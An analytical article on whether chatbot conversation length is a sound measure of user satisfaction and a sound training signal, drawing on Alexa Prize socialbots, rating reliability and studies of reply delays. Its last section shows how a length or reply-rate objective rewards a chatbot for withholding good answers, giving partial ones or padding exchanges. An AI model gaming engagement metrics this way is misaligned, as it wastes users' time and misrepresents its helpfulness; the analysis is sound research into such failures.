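| 1.0 (no error) | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |

The Roving Mind data provide a rough check on the value of 0.3. If the users and both experts responded to the same quality, with independent errors, the reliability of the users' ratings equals the product of the two expert–user correlations divided by the expert–expert correlation. That is 0.538 × 0.401 / 0.705, or about 0.31.

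This estimate rests on only 100 conversations, and the experts worked on the same team, so they may have shared some errors. It also treats as error anything a user felt that an outsider couldn't detect. If a user loved a conversation for private reasons, her rating of 5 accurately records her enjoyment, but the calculation counts it as error. Ratings may therefore measure users' enjoyment more reliably than 0.3 suggests, in which case the true correlation is closer to the observed one.

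Even a correlation of 0.24 would mean that length accounts for only 6% of the variation in error-free ratings.

### The chance of leaving after each reply

Software counts the exchanges in a conversation exactly, but developers usually want length to measure the user's willingness to continue. The length of a single conversation is a very noisy measure of that willingness.

If users stop with the same probability $p$ after every exchange, the average conversation lasts $1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = 1/p$ exchanges, where each term is the chance of reaching that exchange. Individual conversations vary widely around this average, even though all the users are equally willing to continue. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, which is nearly as large as the average when $p$ is small. If $p$ is 5%, one conversation in twenty ends after the first exchange, half are over by the fourteenth,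 and about one in twenty goes past the fifty-eighth.

Athena's real conversation lengths look a lot like this. Among conversations of at least five exchanges the average was 23.7, which is what a constant stopping probability of 5.1% from the fifth exchange onwards would produce. The same probability comes close to matching the other figures that Walker and colleagues report:

| | Athena | Constant stopping probability of 5.1% |
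|---|---|---|
| Average length | 23.7 | 23.7 (by construction) |
| Median length | 17 | 18 |
| Standard deviation | about 20 | 19 |
| Share longer than 75 exchanges | 3% | 2.5% |

The match shows that nearly the whole range of conversation lengths could arise even if every user liked Athena equally. The users may still have differed, because a mixture of patient and impatient users can produce a similar distribution.

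If half of a chatbot's users have a 5% chance of stopping after each exchange and the other half have a 10% chance, the first group averages 20 exchanges and the second averages 10. This big difference in willingness to continue accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in conversation length, and the rest comes from chance within each group.

If length had a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of willingness, and ratings had a reliability of 0.3, Athena's 0.134 would imply a true correlation of about 0.77. This estimate is far too fragile to use, because both reliabilities are assumptions and the formula requires the errors in length and rating to be unrelated. One insulting reply can make a user both leave and give a 1, in which case the correction overestimates the true correlation. Still, the calculation shows that enjoyment and willingness to continue could be closely linked despite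 the weak observed correlation. Even then, length would be nearly useless for judging a single conversation.

The stopping probability is far from constant in ordinary use of ChatGPT. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones, so the stopping probability fell from about 82% to about 26%. People with a single question leave after the first reply, and those who remain had more to ask from the start, so the fall is not evidence that users enjoyed the conversation more as it went on.

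### Leaving for other reasons

A user continues when the next exchange seems worth more than whatever else they could be doing. A bad reply makes the next exchange seem less worthwhile, but many other things affect the user's decision even when nothing is wrong with the chatbot.

Some users start a conversation by accident. Alana's developers thought that many conversations of fewer than three turns began this way, and removed conversations that short from their training data, along with the longest 5%. The two groups made up about 14% of the data, which suggests that roughly 9% of conversations had fewer than three turns. Other users have to stop because dinner is ready or someone has come into the room, and these interruptions cut off good and bad conversations alike.

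Users also leave because they have what they came for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their work on continuation that a user may stop because the chatbot answered the question. For an assistant, a high probability of stopping after a good answer is a success. The same can be true for a socialbot if the user only wanted a joke.

Alexa Prize users choose when to stop, so Walker and colleagues may be right that most long conversations come from engaged users. That doesn't mean short conversations come from bored users, and a developer can treat length as a score only if both are true.

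### Slow replies

Users may also leave because a reply took too long, regardless of its content. This effect is difficult to measure because long answers take longer to write and hard questions need long answers. Chen and colleagues separated the wait from the content in two large sets of real conversations. They also compared how the wait affected whether users continued with how it affected which answer they preferred.

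The researchers' first source was compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can then vote for the better answer or ask a follow-up. For 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026, they measured how slow each answer was for its length, compared with other answers from the same model in the same month. Because slow answers might still differ in content from fast ones, they also made estimates using only the delay predicted by how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. Congestion at the company running the model has little to do with what any one visitor asked.

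When the first exchange took about 2.7 times as long as usual, visitors were 1.8 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23.1%. The estimate from congestion alone was similar, at 2.0 points (standard error 1.0). Doubling the wait reduced the chance of a second question by about 1.3 points. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

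WildChat, the second source, provided 4.4 million replies. Users continued after 39.2% of them, and an equivalent increase in slowness lowered that share by 1.3 points, or by 1.8 points when the researchers estimated the effect from congestion alone. The evidence is clearest for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4-class models and o1, the congestion estimate was +1.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, so it's unclear whether delays made those users less likely to continue.

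Delays did not detectably change which answer compar:IA visitors voted for, but replaying a stored answer instead of generating a fresh one did. The site sometimes replayed answers to save money. A replayed answer filled the screen almost at once, while a fresh one appeared gradually as the model wrote it. When a stored answer was available, the site chose between the two at random. Replaying an answer cut its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Voters were also more likely to call a replayed answer superficial or incorrect, even when other visitors had seen the identical text appear gradually.

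| What changed | Effect on winning a vote | Effect on asking a second question |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer appeared at once | −25.8 points (standard error 4.4) | +0.8 points (0.6) |
| Congestion made answers about 2.7 times slower | −2.9 points (2.5) | −2.0 points (1.0) |

Judgments of an answer and decisions to continue thus depended on different things. The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Most of the replayed answers were to short, common questions, and fewer than 9% of those visitors asked a second question anyway, which left little room for a drop. A vote between two answers is also different from a score for a whole conversation. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that votes and continuation measure a single quantity called satisfaction.

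They also complicate comparisons of conversation length between fast and slow chatbots. If a change of 1.3 percentage points raised the probability of stopping after each exchange from 5% to 6.3%, the average conversation would shrink from 20 exchanges to about 16. Nobody has shown that the effect is this large in social chatbots. Even so, a developer who switches to a slower model and sees shorter conversations should check the response times before concluding that the replies are worse.

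### Errors that users put up with

Users often stay after a bad reply. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied the part of Chirpy Cardinal that generated replies with GPT-2. They defined eight types of dissatisfaction, including asking for clarification, criticising the bot, objecting to a personal question and asking to stop. They admit that asking to stop is ambiguous, because every user has to end the conversation eventually.

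An annotator then looked for errors in 100 randomly chosen replies and found them in 53. For instance, the bot ignored the user or asked for something the user had already said. Only 8 of the 53 errors led the user to express dissatisfaction in the next message, so most errors can't be detected from where the user stopped. Some users responded by helping the bot, and one explained to Chirpy Cardinal that cleaning your room means picking things up and putting them away.

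Users tolerated repetition least. It predicted six of the eight types of dissatisfaction, including requests to stop. Logical errors, such as replying "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions visiting grandma, predicted none. Users who had already expressed dissatisfaction were more likely to quit when the bot made another error, so a departure is sometimes due to an earlier reply rather than the last one.

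See and Manning also trained a model to predict whether a possible reply would lead to dissatisfaction. Its predictions correlated at 0.28 with human labels of user dissatisfaction and at 0.21 with requests to stop, but had no detectable correlation with the bot's errors. The model had learned mainly to detect users who were already unhappy, which is easier than detecting a bad reply.

The dissatisfaction model was more useful for choosing between replies to the same message, where the user's mood is the same for every candidate. GPT-2 generated 20 candidate replies for each of 270 conversations in which a good reply was possible. A member of the team compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to another picked at random, without knowing which was which. The evaluator preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest.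 This improvement is modest and depends on one person's judgment.

In that study, the researchers decided which messages counted as dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) relies on users' own reports instead, and finds that a user's next message in a text chat reveals dissatisfaction to some extent. A change in how the person writes may be one of the better clues.

### When people stop talking to each other

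Even a deliberate ending can come at a time the person didn't want. In 2021 Mastroianni, Gilbert, Cooney and Wilson published two studies of when human conversations end, which Mastroianni retells in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?* In the first, the researchers asked 806 people online about their most recent conversation, usually with someone they knew well. In the second, they put 366 people in pairs and told them to talk for as long as they liked, between 1 and 45 minutes. The researchers interrupted 57 of the 183 pairs at the 45-minute limit, and the figures below exclude those pairs.

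| | Most recent conversation | Conversation in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ended when the person wanted | 17% | 16% |
| Person wanted it to end sooner | 48% | 52% |
| Person wanted it to continue | 34% | 31% |
| Average gap between actual and desired length | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

About a third of people wanted their conversations to last longer, so Mastroianni says newspapers misread the results when they reported that conversations go on too long. In the laboratory, partners wanted to stop 10 minutes apart on average, and their guesses about when the other wanted to stop were off by 9 minutes. Only 30% of the conversations ended when at least one partner wanted them to.

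Most of this should matter less with a chatbot, which has no wishes to accommodate. Soper and colleagues point out that socialbot users can stop or redirect the bot whenever they like. In 9.3% of cases, users ignored the bot's opening "how are you" and changed the subject. Conversation length therefore probably reflects a person's wishes more closely with a chatbot than with another human.

People who don't need to be polite can still misjudge what they will enjoy. Chicago Booth's *You Have More to Say than You Think* describes experiments by Kardas, Schroeder and O'Brien in which people expected to run out of things to say to a stranger. Some chose to end a long conversation early, but those the researchers made keep talking ended up happier. If chatbot users make the same mistake, some leave conversations they would have kept enjoying.

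People can enjoy a conversation even if it ends sooner than they wanted. In Mastroianni's studies, people who wanted to keep talking were as happy as those whose conversation ended at the right moment, and both groups were happier than people who felt it had dragged on. A user who leaves a chatbot after six exchanges, still wanting more, may well give it a 5.

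## The case for length as a training signal

Conversation length is a poor guide to whether one user enjoyed one conversation. But a model trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations can average out much of the noise, and length is available for all of them. The best evidence for training on length comes from two Alexa Prize teams. In 2018, Heriot-Watt researchers trained a model on length to choose replies for their chatbot, Alana. In their test, it beat a model trained on ratings when given enough data. In 2021, Athena's developers found that they could predict length far more accurately than ratings, and argued that this made length the better signal.

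### How the Alana ranker learned from length

*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana, a chatbot made up of smaller bots. One searched the news, another told facts and jokes, another ran a quiz, and several could propose a reply to the same remark. Some bots had priority, so if the weather bot had an answer, Alana used it. Otherwise, a ranker scored the candidates and Alana used the one with the highest score. A trained ranker serves the same purpose as what developers now call a reward model.

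The team built its first ranker by hand. It added points for mentioning the same people and places as the user and for asking a question, which the team hoped would keep the user talking. It deducted points for dullness and repetition. The team then trained a simple linear ranker on users' ratings. The trained ranker averaged 3.28 over 272 live conversations, and the hand-built one averaged 3.26 over 191. Papaioannou and colleagues took this as a sign that training on ratings improves the system, but given how much ratings varied in 2017, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.14.

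Other 2017 teams that trained rankers also used ratings or public collections of text, according to *Conversational AI*. Shalyminov and colleagues wanted to use Alana's unrated conversations too, about half the total. They built a neural network that scores a candidate reply from 0 to 1, based on the reply, the last few messages, and details such as the sentiment of each message and which bot wrote it. They trained one version on ratings and another on conversation length.

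Ratings and lengths describe whole conversations, but a ranker has to score single replies, so Shalyminov and colleagues gave each reply the rating or length of the conversation it came from. Their slides give the example of a chat of 11 messages that received a rating of 2. The user asks when Bob Dylan was born, Alana gives the date, and the user answers "I love him!" Alana's reply was correct and the user seemed happy with it, but it gets the chat's rating of 2 and becomes an example of a bad reply.

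The researchers accepted such errors because they expected them to cancel out. Suppose 52% of the examples of a good kind of reply come from long conversations, compared with 48% for a bad kind. With about 1,250 examples of each, that gap is twice its standard error. Half a million examples should be plenty for common kinds of reply, though not for rare ones. But more data can't correct a systematic error. If a certain bad reply occurs more often in long conversations, extra examples only reinforce the network's high rating of it.

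The researchers rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1. To sharpen the contrast, they used replies from conversations above 0.7 as good examples and those from conversations below 0.3 as bad ones, and discarded the rest. For ratings, this meant 4s and 5s counted as good, 1s and 2s as bad, and 3s were left out. Each version of the network had a dataset of 500,000 examples, half good and half bad, with a tenth set aside for tuning and another tenth for testing.

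Shalyminov and colleagues excluded the shortest conversations and the longest 5%, where some users had just repeated themselves. They also dropped quiz questions and other turns that weren't natural conversation. This filtering made sense, but it means that the experiment tested length only on filtered conversations. The length cutoffs also removed only the extremes, so a user who repeated himself enough to reach the 90th percentile would still have supplied dozens of examples of "good" replies.

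### Precision on praised replies

The researchers needed a test that relied on neither ratings nor length, so they looked for moments when users praised Alana. They used automatic sentiment analysis and hand-picked phrases to find 605 different remarks, such as "that's pretty cool". They treated the reply just before the praise as good. They paired each of these 24,982 replies with a random one from elsewhere in the data and measured precision, the share of pairs in which the ranker scored the praised reply higher, which would be 0.5 by chance.

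| Ranker | Trained on length | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Network designed for task-oriented dialogue | 0.365 | 0.584 |
| Alana's neural ranker | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Alana's neural ranker, up to 1,000,000 examples | 0.87 | – |

With equal amounts of data, ratings were the better signal for all three models. For Alana's neural ranker the difference was small, about 570 pairs out of nearly 25,000. The version trained on length overtook the ratings version once it had slightly more than 500,000 examples, and reached 0.87. Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues explain in *Alana v2*, their account of the 2018 socialbot, that they couldn't expand the ratings data in the same way because they had more or less run out of rated turns.

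Shalyminov and colleagues' results support the claim that training on the length of many unrated conversations can work better than training on ratings of half as many. They conclude more broadly that developers no longer need to collect ratings, which is slow and expensive. But the advantage of length depended on the model. The linear ranker never did as well with length as with ratings, however much data it had, and the network designed for task-oriented dialogue did worse than chance when trained on length.

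The evidence also comes entirely from recorded conversations. Cercas Curry and colleagues had not deployed the length-trained ranker by the 2018 semi-finals because Alana had several new bots whose replies the model had never seen. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon released both trained models in *Neural Response Ranker for Alana, Heriot-Watt University's Alexa Prize Socialbot*, but the competition's rules prevented them from sharing users' conversations, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

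### Were the bad replies too easy?

Alana's ranker normally chose between replies that several bots had written for the same remark. But in the test, the bad reply came from a random point in the data, usually from a different conversation. Shalyminov's doctoral thesis, *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), prints some of the pairs. In one, the user is talking about Darth Vader. The good reply offers news about a *Star Wars* comic, and the bad one defines an aeroplane. In another, the user has asked for the news, and the bad reply is "Hiya! What do you want to talk about?" A ranker can reject these replies because they don't fit the conversation, even if it can't predict which fitting reply a user would enjoy more. The thesis calls the model's output a "relevance score".

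Later studies found that a ranker can do well against random replies but much worse against plausible ones. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, trained a ranker to pick the correct reply from among random wrong ones. It succeeded in 84.9% of cases against five new random replies, but in only 68.4% when people had written the wrong replies to resemble the conversation. *Pneg* (2022) reports a larger fall on a different dataset, from 0.815 to 0.316. These rankers were trained on random wrong replies, whereas Alana's was trained on real replies from short or low-rated conversations, so its score might not fall as far. But its score of 0.87 against random replies doesn't show how well it would do against plausible ones.

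The neural ranker must have learned more than matching topics to get its high scores, because Alana's hand-built ranker gave a lot of weight to shared names and still scored only 0.478. (The hand-built ranker also penalised replies that resembled the bot's previous ones, which may have counted against staying on a subject.) With length labels, the neural ranker could have learned to use a reply's position in the conversation. A conversation of 4 exchanges contains only opening replies, while one of 40 contains nine later replies for every opening one. Greetings and first questions would therefore be more common among the "bad" training examples even if users liked them, and a network could learn to mark down a reply like "Hiya!" for that reason alone. Shalyminov and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their published results can't rule it out.

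The researchers wanted to test replies that users complained about, but this wasn't practical because they would have needed a better reply to the same remark, and random sampling almost never finds one.

In *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), from the team behind Athena, later ran a harder test. They recorded every reply Athena could have given at a particular moment, and annotators (the researchers and their lab-mates) marked the ones they would say next. None of the rankers had been trained on the length of Athena's conversations, but one version of DialogRPT had been trained on a similar signal. Other researchers had trained DialogRPT on Reddit discussions. This version predicts how long a thread will follow from a comment, and another predicts upvotes.

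| Ranker | Chose a reply that annotators had marked |
|---|---|
| DialogRPT, upvotes | 29.2% |
| DialogRPT, thread length | 47.2% |
| Athena's hand-written rules, which mostly stay on topic | 56.2% |
| Ranker trained on the annotators' choices | 70.8% |

The thread-length version did much better than the upvote version, which is a point in favour of length. With three or four candidates on average, picking at random would succeed at least 29% of the time, so the upvote version may have been no better than chance. But rules that mostly kept Athena on topic did better than either. The test had only 89 sets of replies, and Reddit threads differ from spoken chat in many ways, so the gap between 47% and 56% may not be reliable. The ranker trained on people's judgments of individual replies was clearly the best.

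### Longer conversations contain more praise and more complaints

Shalyminov and colleagues chose length partly because it seemed to reflect what users said. Length correlated at 0.67 with the number of turns in which users praised the bot, whereas ratings correlated with that number at only 0.11. But length also correlated at 0.49 with the number of turns containing negative remarks, such as "sounds dumb". Length probably correlates with both praise and criticism because longer conversations have more room for remarks of every kind.

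Suppose that users praise the bot in 4% of exchanges and criticise it in 1.5%, no matter how long the conversation lasts or how much they enjoy it:

| | 10 exchanges | 40 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of positive remarks | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Expected number of negative remarks | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The longer conversation has four times as many of both. If $q$ is the constant chance of a remark in each exchange, and conversation length has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between length and the number of remarks is

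$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\sigma^2}{(1-q)\mu + q\sigma^2}}$$

With a mean and standard deviation of 20 exchanges, the correlation is 0.67 for positive remarks and 0.48 for negative ones. These almost exactly match the reported figures, although length has nothing to do with enjoyment in this example. The correlation is higher for praise only because praise is more common. The rates are invented to match the reported figures, and Shalyminov and colleagues don't report the real ones. If the real rates are lower, they would give lower correlations, and some of the 0.67 might reflect real enjoyment, but the counts alone can't show that it does.

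Ratings are another hint that the counts partly measure length. Users who made more negative remarks gave very slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.04). This makes sense if users who stay longer complain more often and also give slightly higher ratings, but would be odd if complaints reflected only displeasure.

Dividing by the number of turns would solve the problem. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe the measure as a ratio of turns, but the original paper and the thesis both describe it as a number of turns, and their figures are identical. If it was a ratio, the 0.49 would weaken the case for length, because users in longer conversations would have complained at a higher rate.

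Athena's data offer a better comparison, since Walker and colleagues appear to have used the share of exchanges that contained compliments or complaints.

| | Compliments | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.216 | 0.022 |
| Correlation with rating | 0.068 | −0.074 |

The correlation between length and compliments is much lower than Alana's 0.67, but it is positive and higher than the one for ratings. This is some of the best evidence that users are happier in long conversations, although Athena's software counted remarks like "oh really" and "i never knew that" as compliments. When users complained more, ratings were slightly lower, as expected, but conversations were not shorter. Training a model on length would therefore have done almost nothing to discourage replies that led to complaints.

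Another study compared length with users' votes on individual replies and found no relationship. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes about 45,000 exchanges with text chatbots in which users could like or dislike each reply. The researchers tried 30 possible training signals and kept those that were higher for replies users had liked, which ruled out conversation length. Like Shalyminov and colleagues, they saw a need for a substitute for explicit feedback, because people voted too rarely for votes to be a good training signal.

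### Athena: length is easier to predict than ratings

The second argument for length comes from the study in which Walker and colleagues tried to predict both the rating and the length of Athena's conversations. They wanted a formula that could guide Athena's choices during a conversation. The models used two sets of features. The general set could be calculated for any chatbot and included the typical length of the user's messages and how often the user complimented the chatbot, complained or asked it to repeat something. The Athena-specific set added information about topics, such as the share of the conversation spent on films.

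The table shows R-squared for three of the models. R-squared is the share of variation in ratings or lengths that a model accounts for, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Rating, Athena-specific features | Length, Athena-specific features | Length, general features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.074 | 0.684 | 0.179 |
| Random forest | 0.056 | 0.918 | 0.862 |
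| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.135 | 0.975 | 0.842 |

The best model accounted for less than 14% of the variation in ratings, but a random forest using only general features accounted for 86% of the variation in length. Walker and colleagues conclude that length may be a more reliable measure than ratings for training dialogue systems automatically. They add that length is less subjective, because users are volunteers and "only converse at length if they are ...". They cite the Alana result in support.

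A measure can be easy to predict without reflecting satisfaction. The size of an audio file predicts the duration of a recording almost perfectly, but neither shows whether the speakers got on. Predictability can even be evidence against a measure. If a socialbot's conversations were long mainly because it misheard people, a model could predict length very accurately from requests for repetition. That accuracy would show that length measures mishearing, and training the bot to produce longer conversations would make the bot worse.

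A low R-squared also doesn't show that ratings are a bad target. If only about 30% of the variation in ratings is systematic, as the re-rated Roving Mind conversations suggest, no model can reach an R-squared much above 0.3, and a model that reaches 0.135 explains nearly half of the predictable variation. The random part of a rating slows training but averages out with enough data. More data won't help if length rewards the wrong thing, so a noisy measure of satisfaction can be a better training signal than a precise measure of something else.

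The argument about subjectivity has a similar weakness. Some of the variation between raters reflects real differences in how much they liked talking to Athena, and a developer who wants satisfied users would want to keep that variation. Conversation length avoids differences in how people use a five-point scale, but it varies with how much free time they have.

### Do the features reveal the length?

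An R-squared of 0.862 is also suspiciously high, because the rate of compliments can't predict when an interruption will make a user leave. Yet the best model, with an R-squared of 0.975, had a typical error of less than three exchanges. One explanation is that the features reveal the length of the finished conversation. This is an inference from the published figures, and Walker and colleagues don't report testing it directly.

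Older PARADISE studies had used counts, such as the number of apologies, which grow as a conversation gets longer. Walker and colleagues were aware of this problem and used only frequencies and medians. But the denominator of a frequency can be the length of the conversation. If a user gives one compliment in 17 exchanges, the feature is 1/17, or 0.0588, which points to a conversation of 17 exchanges or a multiple of 17. In one of the paper's examples, comic books took up 13 of 41 exchanges, or 0.317, and no conversation shorter than 41 exchanges can produce exactly that fraction. A second feature from the same conversation has the same denominator and narrows the possible lengths further. The researchers standardised the features, which changes their scale but keeps the information about length.

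The results for the general features fit this explanation. A linear model can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as a feature increases, but the length jumps from 17 to 33 to 16 as the fraction rises from 1/17 (0.0588) to 2/33 (0.0606) to 1/16 (0.0625). A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits a feature's range into narrow bands and makes a separate prediction for each. It can learn that values around 0.0588 usually mean 17 exchanges and values around 0.0606 usually mean 33. This would explain why the linear fit is 0.179 and the random forest's is 0.862, and why the paper's decision trees split on the frequency of compliments several times in a row.

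Real behaviour could also produce a gap between the two models. Compliments might matter only above a certain rate, or only for users who write long messages. But for ratings, where denominators would help little, the random forest did slightly worse than the linear model, at 0.056 against 0.074.

Walker and colleagues also removed between one and three features at a time and checked whether length was still predictable. A decision tree's R-squared, originally 0.819, stayed between 0.743 and 0.834. This shows that no single feature was responsible, but every remaining frequency had the same denominator. Removing the median number of exchanges per topic caused the largest drop. That feature isn't a fraction, and in a conversation with only one topic it would equal the length.

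The researchers also tried to predict from the first 10 or 15 exchanges whether a conversation would fall short of the median of 17. The random forest's R-squared was 0.361 after 10 exchanges and 0.812 after 15, which they describe as excellent. However, the errors they report imply that the short and long groups were almost equal in size, so the data must still have included conversations that had already ended. If users stop with a constant probability of 5.1%, which matches Athena's lengths well, about 87% of the conversations that fall short of 17 exchanges end before the fifteenth. A model using only whether a conversation had ended before the tenth or fifteenth exchange would have an R-squared of about 0.34 or 0.79 respectively, only slightly below the real models' results.

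A fairer test would include only conversations that lasted at least 10 exchanges, calculate every feature from the first 10, and predict how many more exchanges followed. Every frequency would then have the same denominator, so a good prediction would have to come from how the conversation was going.

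## How a length objective can reward redundant replies

Training a chatbot to produce longer conversations can reward replies that waste the user's time. A redundant reply repeats content, asks for something the user has already said, or spreads an answer over more exchanges than the user needs. Each one adds an exchange if the user continues the conversation, so redundant replies can raise the average length. It is less clear whether chatbots learn to give them. One chatbot learned to ask a question in every message when questions earned a reward, but a chatbot trained on length alone showed no clear sign of padding.

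### When a delay makes the conversation longer

Suppose a chatbot has a good reply ready, and that giving it now leads to $M$ further exchanges on average. The chatbot could also give a redundant reply first and save the good one for the next exchange. Let $f$ be the stopping probability after the redundant reply. If the user leaves, there are no further exchanges. If she stays, she sends another message, gets the good reply and continues for $M$ more exchanges. The expected number of further exchanges is

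$$(1-f)(1+M)$$

which is greater than $M$ whenever

$$f < \frac{1}{1+M}$$

With $M = 9$, the threshold is 10%. If only 5% of users leave after the redundant reply, the expected number of further exchanges rises from 9 to 9.5, although the users have gained nothing.

This assumes that users who stay are as patient as before. If the redundant reply annoys them, the good reply will lead to fewer exchanges, $M'$, and the gain can disappear:

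| What the chatbot does | Users who leave after the redundant reply | Exchanges that follow the good reply | Expected further exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the good reply now | – | 9 | 9.00 |
| Delays it | 5% | 9 | 9.50 |
| Delays it | 10% | 9 | 9.00 |
| Delays it, with mild annoyance | 5% | 8.5 | 9.03 |
| Delays it, with more annoyance | 5% | 8 | 8.55 |

The gain vanishes once $M'$ falls below about 8.5, which happens if annoyance shortens the later conversation by only half an exchange. This discourages redundant replies somewhat, but only if the training method counts the later loss. A developer who scores each reply by whether the user sent one more message would miss that loss.

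The threshold is easier to interpret if users have the same stopping probability $p$ after every ordinary reply, because then $M = (1-p)/p$ and $1/(1+M)$ is simply $p$. A redundant reply therefore lengthens the conversation when users are less likely to leave after it than after an ordinary reply. Athena's conversation lengths fit a constant stopping probability of 5.1%, so a redundant reply from Athena would have lengthened conversations only if fewer than about one user in twenty left after it. More users than that would probably leave after blunt repetition. Fewer might leave after a reply that delays an answer, because users who have asked a question have a reason to wait for the answer.

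The incentive to delay is strongest when a good answer ends the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that WildChat users continued 17.6% of the time after a first reply and 73.5% of the time after later ones. If users always continued at these rates, a first reply would lead to an average of 0.66 further exchanges. Putting off the answer would then lengthen the average conversation unless more than 60% of users gave up. If 30% gave up, the average would rise to 1.16 further exchanges. Nobody has tested this calculation on those users.

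The chatbot could also delay more than once. With $M = 9$ and $f = 5\%$, two redundant replies in a row raise the expected number of further exchanges to 9.98. If $f$ never rose, a chatbot that never gave the good reply would score highest, with an average of 19 further exchanges. Real users would lose patience long before that, but the objective doesn't limit the delay.

### Why a complete answer can score worse

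Some developers use an even simpler target, which is whether the user replies at all. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. A complete answer would be six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one, while a partial answer would be that it depends on how firm she likes the yolk. If 30% of users send another message after the complete answer and 80% do after the partial one, a model trained on this target will learn to give the partial answer. Collecting more data will only reinforce this tendency, because users do reply more often to the partial answer.

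The target also treats all replies alike. "Thanks, and how do I peel it?" counts the same as "you didn't answer me".

Penalising every extra exchange would also be a mistake. A chatbot that doesn't know which country a user lives in may have to ask before it can answer a question about tax. Asking is worth an extra exchange when the answer depends on something the chatbot can't know and it can't cover the possibilities briefly. The egg question doesn't need a clarifying question, because a single sentence can cover both cases.

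### Kinds of redundant reply

**Repeated content** is the easiest kind to recognise. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's Meena, includes a sample chat about travel in which five of Meena's ten replies are nearly the same sentence about wanting to go to Japan. The person asks whether Meena is lying, then says this is making them sad, then complains of being blocked out. Meena gives the same sentence each time, and the person still asks another question. Counting exchanges would count all of these turns as engagement.

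Redundant questions may be more of a problem for a length objective than repeated content, because users seem to tolerate them better. In the sample of 100 generated replies from Chirpy Cardinal, See and Manning found 12 that asked for something the user had already said and 6 that repeated the bot's own content. Redundant questions led to complaints about repetition, but See and Manning don't list them among the errors that significantly raised requests to stop, which do include repeated content. The samples were too small to rule out such an effect. If redundant questions annoy people without driving them away, a length objective would fail to discourage them.

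Chirpy Cardinal's developers had the bot normally choose a generated reply that contained a question, because users were often unsure what to say when it gave no clear direction. See and Manning note that constant questions can tire people. The developers kept these generated discussions to an average of 2.75 bot messages because longer ones tended to go wrong.

Misunderstandings lengthen a conversation when the user has to rephrase a request. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) explains how this happens in customer service. The software assigns each message an intent and gives the matching response. If it assigns the rephrased request the same wrong intent, the customer gets the same response again. Customers with a problem to solve may try several times, which makes the stopping probability low for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. The same thing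 happened in some of Alana's longest conversations.

**Answers delivered in pieces** are the hardest to detect, since every piece can be new and relevant. In a mild example, a user asked XiaoIce the time and got an answer only after some other chat. Padding can also occur within replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that converse by voice, found that later replies in three-turn dialogues contained more text but proportionally less new information. This doesn't show that the models added exchanges.

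### Two Athena conversations of 41 exchanges

Walker and colleagues recorded two 41-exchange conversations with students, one rated 5 and the other 1. An exchange count is therefore a poor guide to such differences.

The published part of the conversation rated 5 covers 13 exchanges about comic books. Athena moved from the student's reading habits to films, trivia and superpowers. When it asked which DC character should cross over into the Marvel films, the student named Scarlet Witch, who already belongs to Marvel. Athena didn't catch the mistake and replied that this made sense. The student still kept giving full answers and found the last piece of trivia "pretty funny".

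The published part of the other conversation covers five exchanges about films. Athena offered a fact about Scarlett Johansson dyeing her hair for a role, then responded to two answers of "i don't care" by going back to *Black Panther*, asking for opinions on a film the student had already said they hadn't seen. The wording was new each time, so software that looked for repeated phrases would not have flagged these replies.

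Alana's training method would have labelled all the replies in both conversations as equally good. These two examples don't show how often this happens with ordinary users. A student helping with a research project may put up with more than someone at home who can say "stop". The rating of 1 also covers 36 other exchanges.

### Longer conversations between simulated speakers

Developers can avoid testing users' patience by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, with models trained on film subtitles. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it more often takes actions that lead to a high reward. Half of the reward in this study was for replies that made sense in context, a quarter for replies unlikely to provoke a dull response, and a quarter for saying something different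 from the same speaker's previous message.

The researchers used dialogue length to measure the result but did not include it in the reward. They ended a dialogue if either speaker produced one of eight dull phrases, such as "I don't know", or if two consecutive messages from the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. They also limited each dialogue to fewer than eight messages.

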